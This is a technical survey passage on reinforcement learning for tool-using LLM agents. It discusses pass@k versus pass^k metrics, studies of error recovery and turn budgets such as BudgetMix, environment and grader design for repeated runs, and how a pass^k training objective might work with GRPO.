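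In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion. They argue that an agent's abilities depend on both the number of attempts and how much it can do in each one. Their measure, PASS@(k,T), is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows at most T rounds of tool use. For a question such as "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?", an agent has to find the director before it can search for the nationality, so extra attempts with only one search each cannot replace the second search.

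Zhai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions that required searching a small set of paragraphs. They trained another copy to imitate expert solutions to the same questions. Each test category had 100 questions, and every model made 64 attempts per question. The table shows the number of questions solved at least once.

| Questions | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
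|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the dependent searches, the agent solved five new questions after reinforcement learning and no longer solved one. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the training expanded what the agent could do. But if gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven among six questions would occur about 22% of the time. The independent searches also had five gains and one loss, and combining the two categories lowers the probability to about 4%. Failing a question in 64 attempts is also weak evidence that the agent can't solve it. The evidence that reinforcement learning did better than imitation is stronger. On the dependent searches, the agent trained with reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the imitating agent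 never did, and the reverse was true of one question.

The same agent became slightly less dependable on these questions. Its pass@1 fell from 36.3% to 33.5%, even though it solved more questions at least once. The average success rate on the questions each version solved at least once fell from about 47% to 41%. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always make an agent's success more repeatable, although one training run with 200 questions is limited evidence.

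Imitation can also improve repeatability. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) studied agents that type commands into a terminal and learn from a teacher's runs. With the shortest training horizon, the agent solved 24 tasks, but it solved 15 of them in only one or two of eight attempts. Tripling the horizon mostly increased the number of successes per task rather than adding isolated successes on new tasks.

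Part of the disagreement about new abilities comes from the difference between completing one step and completing a whole task. Suppose a task has 20 steps and training raises the success rate of each step from 70% to 95%. The agent could already do each step, but its chance of completing the task rises from about 0.08% to 36%. Before training, 64 attempts would usually all fail, so the task would appear impossible for the agent.

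### Better recovery, not better steps

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared individual steps. They placed Qwen3-4B and a version trained with GRPO in the same intermediate states and scored 16 possible next actions from each. The trained model chose better actions in only 46.8% of states in a programming task and 42.8% in FrozenLake, a game where the player crosses a grid without falling into holes.

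Training helped the model recover from mistakes but did not help it avoid them. When the researchers inserted a wrong action just before the comparison, the trained model chose better actions than the original in 67.3% of programming states and 65.7% of FrozenLake states. When both models continued from the same error, the trained model completed 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the original. In FrozenLake, it completed 51.3%, compared with 38.6% for the original.

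Recovery takes extra turns, so the benefit depends on how many turns the agent has. The next table gives pass@8, in percent, for Qwen3-4B with a quarter of the maximum turns and with the maximum.

| Task | Original, quarter | GRPO, quarter | Original, full | GRPO, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 30.3 | 28.7 | 61.6 | 72.4 |
| Programming | 34.0 | 29.2 | 48.3 | 59.0 |
| Tool calls | 3.0 | 2.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 |
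| Database queries | 23.1 | 23.1 | 33.5 | 46.0 |

The trained model was better on all four tasks with the full number of turns, but no better on any of them with a quarter of the turns. Some errors also cannot be undone. An agent that refunds the wrong customer may not be able to get the money back, however many turns remain.

Zhu and colleagues therefore varied the number of turns during training, in a method called BudgetMix. For each group of rollouts, they set a limit between 10% and 100% of the maximum and told the model how many turns remained. A run that did not finish within the limit earned no reward. Compared with training at the full limit, BudgetMix raised average pass@8 by 7.5 points when the test allowed a quarter of the turns. When the test allowed all the turns, performance stayed about the same or improved slightly.

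Like Zhai and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning lets agents solve tasks that the original model could not. In their experiments, the trained models stayed ahead of the original as the number of attempts grew. But the results in the table do not establish whether agents gained new abilities, because pass@8 also rises when a rare success becomes more common. Raising an agent's success rate on a task from 5% to 20% increases pass@8 from about 34% to 83%, even though the agent could already solve the task.

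An analysis of probabilities supports the distinction between steps and tasks. On terminal tasks, the trained model's individual actions were usually plausible under the original model. Yet the trained model assigned its own successful runs a far higher total probability than the original model did, a log-probability difference of about 228. Some difference is inevitable because a model tends to give high probability to its own output, but this one is large. It shows how modest changes at each step can add up to a very different distribution over whole runs.

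Better error recovery should raise pass^k when the agent has enough turns, because pass^k requires every attempt to succeed and one uncorrected error can make an attempt fail. Neither study tests this directly, since PASS@(k,T) counts a task as solved after a single success.

### Designing an environment for repeated runs

If several conditions change between runs, an evaluator cannot tell which one caused a failure. A clearer approach is to repeat each task with only the random seed changed, then vary one other factor at a time.

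| Factor | What to vary | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | The seed in every run | The model, temperature and turn limit |
| Starting state | Names, records and screen layout | The tools, rules and difficulty |
| Wording | Phrasing and order of details | The meaning and all necessary details |
| Tool failures | Time-outs and errors at different steps | At least one way to complete the task |
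| Grader | Nothing | The checks, after a full reset of the environment |

*SENTINEL* (2026) describes using separate starting states for training and testing on Tau2-Bench Retail, a later version of tau-bench's shop tasks. Training and testing share the same tools and company rules but have different users, orders and products, so an agent can't score well by memorizing records. The evaluation reports pass^k.

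Training is also affected by whether conditions vary within a group of rollouts or between groups. If a tool fails in only one of eight rollouts, GRPO may give that rollout a negative advantage even though the agent made no mistake. Giving all eight the same failure makes the comparison fair, and other groups can contain different failures. BudgetMix follows this pattern by using the same turn limit for every rollout in a group.

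The grader has to accept different correct ways to complete a task. An agent might check a customer's address before the order or after it, and *EnvFactory* (2026) points out that neither a reference sequence nor the final database alone is enough to judge every run. Its reward combines both:

R = α·R_traj + (1 − α)·R_state − γ·P_length

R_traj measures agreement with a reference sequence of tool calls, R_state compares the final databases, and P_length penalizes unnecessarily long sequences. The weights α and γ control the balance. A high α could make an agent more repeatable by discouraging valid alternatives, which is unnecessary if the customer only cares about the result. But some steps matter in themselves. SENTINEL subtracts 0.5 from the reward if an agent changes data without completing the required identity check, even if the final database is correct.

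A reward for the final result also doesn't show which step went wrong. If an agent finds the right order but refunds the wrong amount, ordinary GRPO gives every turn the same negative advantage, so it discourages the correct lookup along with the wrong refund. Adding a reward for each turn may not fix this. In an example from *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, a lookup in a failed run had an advantage of +0.05 from its own reward, but the penalty for the failed outcome brought the total to −0.65.

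### Training directly for success in every run

No published method appears to train language-model agents directly on pass^k, although a longer search might find one. The closest methods in earlier sections are J1, which rewards a judge only if it is right in both orders, and CC-LEARN, which requires a program to answer at least four of six related questions correctly. Neither requires an agent to succeed in every repeated run of a task.

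Several methods pursue the opposite goal. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) trains a model to succeed at least once in k attempts. In its simple example, a larger k favors a riskier policy, which fails more often but has a better chance of producing one excellent result. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) argues that such training can reduce pass@1, as it did in Lochab and colleagues' experiments.

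A simple reward for repeated success would not work with GRPO. If all eight rollouts earned 1 when every one succeeded and 0 otherwise, they would always have equal rewards, and every advantage would be zero. A designer could instead use the estimator for pass^k. If c of N rollouts succeed, an unbiased update gives each successful rollout the weight

C(c − 1, k − 1) / C(N, k)

and each failed one a weight of zero. For k = 4 and N = 8, the weight is 0.5 when all eight succeed, 0.14 when six succeed and 0.014 when four succeed. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel these differences, so the designer would have to remove it.

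Tasks with three or fewer successes would contribute nothing to this update, so it would be a poor way to learn difficult tasks. It may also be unnecessary if ordinary training can raise every task's success rate to 100%, because pass@1 and pass^k would then both be at their maximum. The choice between them matters when training has to favour some tasks over others. A pass^k objective might be useful late in training, once the agent's success rate is above 50% on most tasks.
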